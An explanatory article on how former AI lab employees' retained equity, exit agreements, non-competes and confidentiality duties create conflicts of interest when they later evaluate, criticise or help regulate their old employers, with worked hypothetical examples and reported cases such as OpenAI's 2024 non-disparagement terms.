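# Ties between former AI lab staff and their old employers, and the conflicts of interest they create

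## What ties can outlast a job at an AI lab, and when do they create a conflict of interest?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's safety staff are the researchers who study how to make a model do what its developers intend (a field called alignment), the engineers who test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the people who write the policies and reports that accompany a release.

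A post-employment tie is any financial, contractual, working or personal link to an employer that continues after the job ends. People who leave an AI lab often have such ties. They may still own its shares, be bound by an agreement to stay silent, advise it, receive money from it or hope to work there again. Most industries have these ties, and they usually aren't a concern. They matter more in AI because few people understand frontier models well, and some of those who leave go on to test, criticise or help regulate the same handful of companies. Their inside knowledge makes them useful judges of a lab, but their ties give outsiders a reason to question how freely they judge it.

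### Where safety staff go

Many people who leave an AI lab join a rival. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and were reportedly worried about OpenAI scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future powerful systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic the same month, in a role that Fortune (2024) described as almost identical to his old one. OpenAI has also hired from Anthropic. Early in 2026 it recruited Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety there, to head Preparedness, its programme for assessing catastrophic risks from its models (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*).

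The available counts cover engineers and researchers in general, so they give only a rough idea of how safety staff move between jobs. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way; for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. According to figures from the firm Zeki, published in Fortune (2026), DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for every one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The comparable figure was 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. All three companies were still growing, but so was the number of former staff.

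Other former staff start companies. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, founded the lab SSI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, recruited 20 people from OpenAI before announcing her own venture in February 2025.

Other former staff leave the industry for non-profit research, government, or third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a lab's models or examine its safety practices. Some join advocacy groups or the charitable funders that support such work. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Joshua Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026 after almost nine years and told colleagues and the public that he thought it was possible to pursue AI safety from outside a frontier lab, Expansión (2026) reported.

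Some staff leave as critics. Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in February 2026 in a New York Times essay about its advertising plans. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) discusses her exit alongside that of Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI.

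### Five kinds of tie

AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which can outlast the job. Employees who leave normally keep their vested equity, the part they have already earned, and lose the rest. A former researcher with vested shares therefore gets richer when her old employer does. She may have little choice about keeping them, since shares in a private company are hard to sell outside a tender offer (an organised sale in which holders may offer some of their shares to named buyers), and a lock-up can bar sales for a period after a stock market listing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the labs, notes that "many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies".

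Contracts also outlast the job. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to disclose the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids any criticism of the company, even if it is based on public facts. Non-compete terms restrict where a person may work next. Nolan cites reports that DeepMind barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while continuing to pay their salaries. A researcher in that position still gets her whole income from a lab she no longer works for.

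Money and access can both tie a former employee to her old lab, because an organisation that evaluates models needs both. Suppose she founds a small testing group, and the lab pays for some of its tests and supplies early versions of its models for all of them. She then depends on the lab's goodwill even if she sold all her shares years ago. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes this as normal in the field, because outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for them, and the company controls the terms in both cases. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems and records. This greater access makes evaluators more dependent on the lab, unless the agreement stops the lab from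 withdrawing access when it dislikes a finding. Alumni schemes, which companies use to stay connected with former staff through events, funding, access or paid work, can create the same dependence on a smaller scale.

A formal role is a seat or title at the old employer. Fidji Simo, one of OpenAI's most senior executives, became a part-time adviser in July 2026 for health reasons. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and then advised the US government body that evaluates frontier models. In September 2026, while he still held the government post, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed him to its board. The foundation said that in his government work he will recuse himself (stand aside because of a conflict of interest) from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

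A former researcher may have ties to a lab that no paperwork records, such as close friends on its safety team or a wish to go back. Returning is a realistic prospect. Aleksander Madry, who had once led OpenAI's Preparedness team, left the company in May 2026 and announced his return in October, after its chief scientist asked him back. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes him as saying that his departure had come to look more like a sabbatical. Nothing in the article suggests that the prospect of returning influenced anything he said in between, but anyone who might want to be asked back has some reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

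### When a tie becomes a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, distinguished the primary interest set by a professional's duty, such as a patient's health or sound research, from secondary interests, which are anything else the person stands to gain, such as income. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one. In 2009 a US Institute of Medicine committee built on this in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which described a conflict as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence.

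For someone evaluating an AI model, the primary interest is an accurate account of whether the model is safe, and the ties listed above are secondary interests. The committee called most secondary interests legitimate, and even desirable within limits. It said that rules focus on money because money is easier to count and regulate than other interests, not necessarily because it corrupts more. The US Office of Research Integrity notes that non-financial conflicts, such as the wish for recognition, are common throughout academic research.

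A conflict of interest arises from a person's situation, whether or not they give in to it, so pointing one out does not accuse them of bias. People often reply that money would never sway them, but the committee argued that outsiders can rarely establish a motive and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It also considered decisions hard to judge, though people with conflicts often ask critics to look at theirs. Those who depend on the decisions often lack the knowledge to assess them, and those who have it may reach a verdict only after the harm is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side. Even sincere people can be biased, and the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct because the biased person does not know it is happening.

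The complaint that such rules burden the honest majority for the misconduct of a few is partly true, and it is a fair reason to keep the rules proportionate. But it doesn't help an outsider tell whether a given evaluator is honest.

The definition also leaves out some real dilemmas. A former employee who has promised confidentiality but knows of an undisclosed danger has both a duty to keep her promise and a duty to warn others. The committee calls this a conflict of obligation and gives the example of a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease and might infect someone else. If the former employee would also lose her shares by speaking up, she has a conflict of interest as well.

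### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors must be independent both in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact means freedom from influences that compromise judgement, and independence in appearance means the absence of circumstances that would make an informed outsider doubt that freedom. The US Government Accountability Office used the words "fact and appearance" in its 2002 auditing standards, but its later standards call independence in fact "independence of mind".

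An evaluator's actual independence can differ from how independent she appears. A scrupulous evaluator with a large shareholding in a lab may be independent in fact, but readers of her report couldn't know that. Another evaluator with no shares or friends at the lab may look independent, yet soften a paragraph to keep access to the next model.

The Institute of Medicine committee was wary of describing conflicts as merely apparent. It thought the phrase implied that a conflict becomes real only once someone has misbehaved, and that it let badly informed critics cast suspicion on proper conduct. The GAO standards partly address the second concern because their test is what a reasonable third party would conclude after weighing all the relevant facts, including any safeguards, so a hostile headline is not enough.

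### What makes a conflict more or less serious

The committee insisted that conflicts come in degrees, and listed six questions for grading them. Three do most to separate one former lab employee from another: how large the interest is, how much discretion the person has over the result, and how easily others can check the work. (The other questions concern the length and closeness of the relationship, which can be counted towards size, and the importance and reach of what is at stake, which is high for almost anyone who judges a frontier model.)

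Two hypothetical employees, Ruth and Owen, left an AI lab in the same year, and each kept vested shares worth $3 million. Ruth, an engineer who had worked there for four years, left to design irrigation pumps. Owen, a safety researcher, now leads audits for a third-party evaluator whose next assignment is their old lab.

The committee advised measuring an interest against typical income in the profession. If Owen's peers earn $200,000 a year, his shares are worth 15 years' pay, and a damning report that took 5% off the share price would cost him $150,000. Ruth would lose the same amount, but she has no say over the report, and her work doesn't require her to judge the lab. So she has a tie but no conflict of interest, though that could change if a legislature invited her to testify on whether the lab's models are safe.

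Owen has considerable discretion. He chooses which dangerous tasks to try and how many attempts to allow, decides whether a partial success counts, and writes the summary. A clinical researcher has similar discretion when deciding whom to enrol in a trial and which side effects to attribute to the drug. Owen's work is also hard to check, because outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the same access, and confidentiality terms may keep the records private. His position is serious on all three counts.

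If Owen sells his shares, he removes his largest financial interest, but he keeps his friendships and would still be judging work he may have helped to produce. The GAO standards treat recent employment by the audited body as a threat in its own right if the person's position allowed them to influence the subject of the audit. If he keeps the shares but runs a fixed set of tests, has a colleague without ties score the answers, and lets a second organisation repeat a sample, his $3 million stake poses less risk. The committee's condition was that the reviewers have no conflicts themselves, which may be hard to arrange in a field where so many experts own equity.

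The evaluator could also take Owen off the job or impose a cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving the lab during which he may not handle its affairs. But it would then lose the help of the person who knows the lab best. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) judges that a blanket exclusion of everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. The medical committee likewise accepted conflicts of interest in exceptional cases, such as when a scientist holds the patent on a discovery and may be needed to use the product safely in an early trial.

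### Bias against the old employer

Ties can also make a former employee harsher on the lab, though Owen's so far have all encouraged leniency. The GAO standards list loyalties and preconceptions as threats to objectivity whether they favour or disfavour the subject, and a person who left in anger has a secondary interest in being proved right.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay on what he saw as a broken safety culture. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he chose to work on the problem from outside. He knows unusually well how those reports were produced, and he has also taken a public position on the company. If he later audited OpenAI, a careful reader would want to know both facts, though neither shows that he is wrong.

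A stake in a competitor can also create a conflict of interest. A researcher who moves from one lab to another and receives shares in the second may gain from bad news about the first. Some people have ties to both labs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He criticised both. Ties to rival labs may create opposite biases that offset each other, but outsiders can't measure either bias well enough to tell. An auditor who declares his shares in the lab under test but not his shares in its rival therefore gives readers only part of the information they need.

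## What do former staff still own in their old company?

How long a safety researcher worked at a lab largely determines the size of the stake she keeps after leaving. Her options for using that stake depend mostly on whether the lab is publicly traded.

### From grant to exit

A lab usually promises new hires equity (the grant), which then vests in stages. Suppose a lab grants a researcher, Tessa, 4,000 shares that vest over four years. On a typical schedule, she earns none until she has worked there for a minimum period, often a year, and then earns a batch every month or quarter. If she resigns after two years, she leaves with 2,000 vested shares.

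What former staff own depends on the type of equity they were granted. Some start-ups grant options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and employees who leave may have only a few months to buy the shares before the options lapse. Other start-ups grant restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. At a private company, these sometimes turn into shares only when the company goes public or is sold, so former staff who worked the required time may still be waiting for their shares.

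For years OpenAI gave staff profit participation units, a claim on future profits, instead of stock. Staff could sell these units. In a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital in the winter of 2023–24, outside investors bought employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, HRKatha reported. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its staff now hold ordinary stock. The change makes little difference to a former employee's conflict of interest, since both kinds of holding gain value when the company does well.

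Google DeepMind pays its staff partly in stock of Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company. Once that stock vests, current and former staff can sell it through a broker. DeepMind is only one part of Alphabet, so bad news about its models should move Alphabet's share price less than similar news would move the share price of a company that works only on AI.

### Selling shares in a private company

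Private companies usually restrict transfers of their shares, so former staff mostly depend on tender offers to sell them. The company has a large say in when an offer happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

OpenAI at first gave former staff worse terms than current staff for selling their equity. It held three sale rounds before the summer of 2024. The rounds took place in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024, according to TechBullion. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million, according to CNBC reporting republished by Newsio (2024). Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes unease among current and former employees about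 OpenAI's power to decide who could sell. Reports that the company could claw back vested equity had added to that unease.

OpenAI's documents also contained a clause that some holders feared would let it buy back their shares by force, at its "sole and absolute discretion", for "fair market value". A forced sale at the full current price may sound harmless, but the holder would lose all the later growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in early 2024 to $852 billion in August 2026. (The value of a single share will have risen by less than that, because the company issued new shares along the way.)

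In June 2024 OpenAI reversed its policy and told holders that current and former employees would have the same opportunity to sell in its annual tender offers, except that current staff would have priority if holders offered more shares than the buyers wanted. It also walked back the repurchase clause. A summary of the story on Real Estate Rhythms, a minor website, adds that the offers would include former employees who had joined competitors, which would matter to anyone who had gone to Anthropic.

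That exception remained in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock. Former staff now had the same limit as current staff. Each eligible person could sell up to $10 million, provided that OpenAI had issued them stock units more than two years earlier, but current employees would get preference if the offer was oversubscribed (Fortune, 2024).

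Later sales were much larger. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported a plan for current and former employees to sell shares to investors including Thrive and SoftBank. The sale closed in October 2025 at about $6.6 billion. More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), which cites figures from the Wall Street Journal. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites Bloomberg.

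*Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) cites two unnamed former employees who said that many people had made about $10 million from the buyouts, including some who were never in leadership. This is thin evidence, but the figure is plausible. If just over 600 people shared $6.6 billion in 2025, they averaged about $11 million each.

Anthropic's share sales before its listing totaled billions of dollars but were smaller than OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). In a 2025 buyback, current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). On those terms, Tessa could have sold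 400 of her 2,000 shares but would have had to keep the other 1,600, even if she had wanted to sell them all before becoming an evaluator. Anthropic held another tender offer in April 2026, at a valuation of $350 billion.

Some holders try to get around the restrictions. In May 2026 Anthropic warned would-be buyers and sellers that it doesn't let special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist to hold a particular investment, buy its stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that plenty of these vehicles claimed to have access anyway. Some sign a contract with an authorised holder instead of buying the shares, which is almost impossible for a company to police. Axios expected little enforcement, partly because a legal fight could have delayed the listing. It also noted that under Delaware law, which governs many US companies, a company can't add restrictions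 to shares someone has already acquired without that holder's agreement.

These side deals make a former employee's interests harder to see. She might still be registered as the owner of shares after promising the gains to someone else, so an evaluator that asks its staff only what shares they own could be misled. The deal would also give her old lab a grievance to use against her.

### What a critical report could cost its author

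Suppose Tessa's 2,000 shares in her old lab, which is still private, are worth $400 each, or $800,000 in total. She now works for a third-party evaluator and is about to publish a critical report on the lab.

If the report lowers the share price by 1%, she loses $8,000, which is unwelcome but probably not enough to make her abandon a finding she believes in.

Suppose she also thinks there is a 5% chance that the lab will respond by taking her shares or shutting her out of every future sale. The expected cost is 5% of $800,000, or $40,000, which is five times the loss from the price. At a 1% chance, the two costs would be equal. This can affect her even if the lab has never threatened her or considered retaliating, because she can't be sure the chance is zero if its contracts leave the option open.

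The $40,000 is an upper estimate because it assumes exclusion would cost her the full value of her shares. Missing one tender offer would delay her sale, and the shares might be worth more by the next one. If exclusion cost her a tenth of their value, a 5% chance of it would have an expected cost of $4,000, which is less than the price effect. Her exposure depends on what the lab can do to her, so an evaluator assessing it should read her share agreement as well as ask what her shares are worth.

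A company can single out a former employee when it decides who may sell shares, whereas a fall in the share price hits every shareholder in the same proportion, including the executives who would have to decide whether to punish her. OpenAI's unequal terms before June 2024 applied to all leavers, whether or not they had criticised the company, but they showed how much a private company can vary what the same shares are worth to different people. A binding rule that leavers sell on the same terms as staff would remove much of the risk of being singled out, without changing the value of anyone's holding.

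### What a listing changes

Anthropic was the first frontier AI lab to go public. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The stock closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price (Mint, *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*), which valued the company at about $1.76 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Five days later the stock closed at $81.91, its first close below the offer price (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*).

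Nolan wrote on 28 November that Anthropic's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* put it at $1.5 trillion on 24 November, a figure that fits the share price and the first-day valuation. Nolan's lower figure may leave out shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

The stock lost almost 16% between its first close and 24 November. Journalists mostly attributed the fall to a wider selloff in technology shares. A fall of that size would take about $126,000 off Tessa's $800,000, while her report would cost her $8,000. A former employee with a large holding in a newly listed lab can therefore lose much more from market movements than from her own criticism, although the criticism would still add to her losses.

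A listing doesn't free all of her shares at once. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* set out from the prospectus, the document that a company publishes for investors before it lists. Up to 316 million shares could go on sale on the first trading day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days of the prospectus. The people eligible in that period include former employees and consultants as well as current staff. Later releases follow each set of financial results, and the last large one comes after the results for the third quarter of 2027 or 365 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. (These amounts date from before Anthropic enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million, so the final ones may differ slightly.)

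Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. If the same percentages applied to a former employee with 2,000 shares, she could sell 200 and then 700, and would still hold 1,100. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* gives 15 December as the next release date for shares held by investors who own less than 0.5% of the company. Almost any former researcher would be in that group, unless the separate staff terms apply to her.

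The seven co-founders must hold most of their stock for up to a year, but they could sell some of it sooner. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, each sold shares worth over $280 million to the offering's underwriters the day after the debut.

After their first two chances to sell shares, most Anthropic employees must use a trading plan in which they set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between setting up the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending that to 60 days for many employees. It is unclear whether the policy also applies to former employees.

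Such a plan would suit a former employee who assesses the lab after it goes public. Tessa couldn't sell her shares on the eve of her report while the company was private, but she can once they trade freely. If she sells a week before publishing a damning result, it will look as if she traded on information that other investors lacked, and she may have broken the law. If she doesn't sell, she has a stake in the company she is criticising. A plan that she fixes before the assessment begins avoids the first problem and gradually reduces the second as the sales go through.

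The main benefit comes when the lock-up ends. The lab no longer sets the date, buyer or limit for Tessa's share sales, so the 5% risk in her calculation falls close to zero and she is left with the $8,000. She also loses her excuse for holding the shares, because she couldn't avoid the conflict of interest while the company was private but can now end it by selling.

Former OpenAI staff will have to wait longer for a public listing. The company has filed confidentially for one but doesn't plan to go public before 2027.

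### Jacob Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI when he resigned in September 2026, has no shares in Anthropic but still has some in OpenAI. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios (Mills, 2026), he said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to work there for six months before any stock vested. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said, adding that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Both points rest on his own account, which is the best public evidence available.

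His first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the listing. How much he gave up isn't public. He has said the cost barely affected his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters.

Leaving when he did removed one possible reason to go easy on Anthropic. He still owns part of OpenAI, its main rival, and might gain if Anthropic suffers, but his holdings give little reason to think that money shaped his warning. His resignation statement said that neither company was acting responsibly, and people trying to raise the value of their OpenAI shares don't usually accuse OpenAI of gambling with human lives.

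Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon's sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about the danger. Nor are the Google researchers more likely to be wrong because they were paid for work they had already done.

### Selling, donating, placing in trust or giving up shares

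Selling is the cleanest remedy, but a private lab may not allow it yet, and selling early can be very expensive. Anyone who sold in Anthropic's 2025 buyback did so at a valuation of $61.5 billion and missed most of the rise to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. An evaluator that tells recruits to sell immediately may be asking for something impossible. It could ask them to sell at the first opportunity instead, and keep them away from that lab until they have. (Auditors, whose rules often forbid them to own a client's shares, mostly deal with listed companies and can sell at once.)

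Donating the shares also ends her personal gain, but it passes the interest on to the charity. If she later works for an organisation that the charity funds, she regains part of that interest. This is a real possibility now that donated lab shares help to pay for safety work. Former staff may also find it harder to donate than current staff. In 2024, OpenAI said in messages that future donation rounds would probably be open "to active employees only", according to TechBullion.

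A pledge to donate is weaker than a gift, because the donor keeps the shares for now. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* in the Hindustan Times. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a class of employee shares that have no financial value but carry votes on certain matters. The company allots these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity, so a researcher who pledges most of her stock may have less money at stake in Anthropic but more say in how it is run.

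Tessa could also put her shares in a trust and let an independent trustee decide when to sell, so that nobody could accuse her of timing a sale around her report. In a blind trust, she wouldn't know what the trustee had bought or sold. But she would know that the trust started with 2,000 shares in her old lab, so she would still have an interest in the lab until she could reasonably assume the trustee had sold them. While the lab is private, the trustee would also have to wait for the same tender offers as she would. A trust is therefore most useful after the lab goes public, if she instructs the trustee to sell the lab's shares and buy a broad mix of others.

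Tessa's last option is to give up her shares, which would leave the lab with nothing to take from her. Few people would do this for show. It is also much harder than what Coxon did, because she has already earned her shares and he hadn't yet earned the ones he gave up. An evaluator that required this of everyone would end up hiring people who were already rich, or who had left a lab before they earned much and had seen less of how it worked. If Tessa can sell her shares, giving them up would cost her $800,000 and make her little more independent than selling them would.

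## What may former staff say, and for whom may they work?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI has dropped that demand, but people who leave AI labs still have to keep the labs' secrets, and some can't join a competitor straight away.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI's exit papers asked departing staff to give up any legal claims against the company, to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024. It reported that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity that could be worth millions, according to The Decoder's account at the time.

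Companies often pay departing employees to stay quiet, but they usually offer something the employees haven't already earned. Suppose a lab offers Tessa, the researcher with $800,000 of vested shares, two months' extra salary if she agrees not to criticise it. If she earns $240,000 a year, refusing costs her $40,000. Under OpenAI's terms, refusing could have cost her all $800,000, and signing would have given her nothing new.

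Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and he said he gave up equity so he could criticise it. The equity, which he later valued at roughly $1.7 million, was about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by confidentiality despite refusing to sign.

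OpenAI accepted that the clauses existed but said it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who declined to sign. People deciding whether to sign had no way of knowing that. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who couldn't tell whether a former employee who praised OpenAI or stayed quiet was content or had signed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on 18 May. He wrote that the company would not take back vested equity from people who refused to sign, that the provision embarrassed him and that he hadn't known about it. Four days later Vox published company documents that made his last claim harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the founding papers of the entity that handled OpenAI's equity, and these papers gave the company wide powers to cancel former employees' holdings or block their sale. Chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely,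 so his signature doesn't prove that he knew, but the papers show that the power was part of the company's legal structure and not just a line in a personnel form. Vox also found that OpenAI had given at least two departing employees only seven days to decide.

On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except mutual ones, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Under these terms Kokotajlo would keep his equity, though he had made his choice believing he would lose it. OpenAI still controlled who could sell shares.

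### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, then at DeepMind and formerly at Anthropic. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI. Some signatories feared "various forms of retaliation", a phrase The Verge Today quoted from the letter.

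They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
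4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first demand two weeks earlier. It answered the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline, which met part of the second demand but gave staff no independent organisation to turn to.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept. It would let one employee, who might misjudge the danger, decide that the other routes had failed and publish information that a rival or a hostile government could use. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them broke no law.

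### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, though it never tied them to vested equity, according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. In a July 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that Anthropic had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them that June. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 the company added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks from its models.

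This protects less speech than OpenAI's release did. Someone who still has an old Anthropic agreement can rely on the promise if she criticises the company's testing, but she may be less sure of it if she criticises its lobbying or treatment of staff, because she would have to trust Anthropic to agree that these were safety concerns.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have made a comparable public commitment. There is also no good public evidence that it made departing staff choose between staying silent and keeping their vested equity. They can freely sell their vested Alphabet stock, so DeepMind has less to threaten them with than a private company does.

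### Non-competes and paid leave

DeepMind does more to limit where its former staff can work. Former employees told Business Insider in April 2025 that its paid non-competes bound some staff in Britain for six months and some senior researchers for a year. Google told the publication that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. This statement confirms the practice but doesn't show how many people it affects. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

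English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In 2023 the British government proposed capping these clauses at three months, but it lost office the following year before doing so. Employers can get much the same result from garden leave, which the cap would not have affected. A person on garden leave has resigned but stays on the payroll through her notice period and does no work.

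These restrictions mainly affect people who want to join a rival lab. A non-compete might not stop a safety researcher from joining a government institute or a non-profit that tests models, since neither obviously competes with DeepMind. Garden leave can stop her, because she remains DeepMind's employee until it ends. She also still owes DeepMind an employee's loyalty, so criticizing it publicly is risky. By the time she starts her next job, her knowledge of unreleased models may be a year old. DeepMind wants this delay to make her less valuable to competitors, but her outdated knowledge also makes her less useful to an evaluator.

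OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where they can't use non-competes. California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so a founder who sells her start-up to a lab might still have to accept a non-compete. Since 2024 California has also barred employers from enforcing non-competes signed in other states. An OpenAI researcher can therefore resign and join Anthropic immediately, provided that she takes no secrets with her.

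### What confidentiality still forbids

A former employee who is free to criticise a lab still can't reveal its non-public information. This usually includes unreleased models, training methods, security arrangements, internal test results and messages between colleagues. Labs have good reasons for much of this secrecy. A description of how a model works could help a competitor or a thief, and a lab that expected its safety staff to publish what they saw would share less with them.

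But the rule also stops a critic from citing her evidence. Suppose Tessa's old lab tested a model for hacking ability 11 times and left the three worst results out of its safety report. If Tessa hasn't signed a non-disparagement clause, she can say she considers the testing careless and point out gaps in the published report. She can't mention the three missing results, which would persuade people who don't already trust her. The lab can then dismiss her complaint as the opinion of someone who no longer works there.

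If she becomes an evaluator, she can use the general skills she learned at the lab, but she can't give her new colleagues a list of its undisclosed failures. A contract won't clearly settle the cases in between. For example, she might suggest that they test hacking more thoroughly than usual. Any good evaluator could suggest that, but she would be doing so because of what she knows from the lab.

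### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws make exceptions to confidentiality, mostly for reports to the authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies from using agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The following month a US senator asked Altman for records about them, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Another federal law protects anyone, including a former employee, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law.

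Neither exception helps much if a dangerous practice is legal. California filled part of this gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

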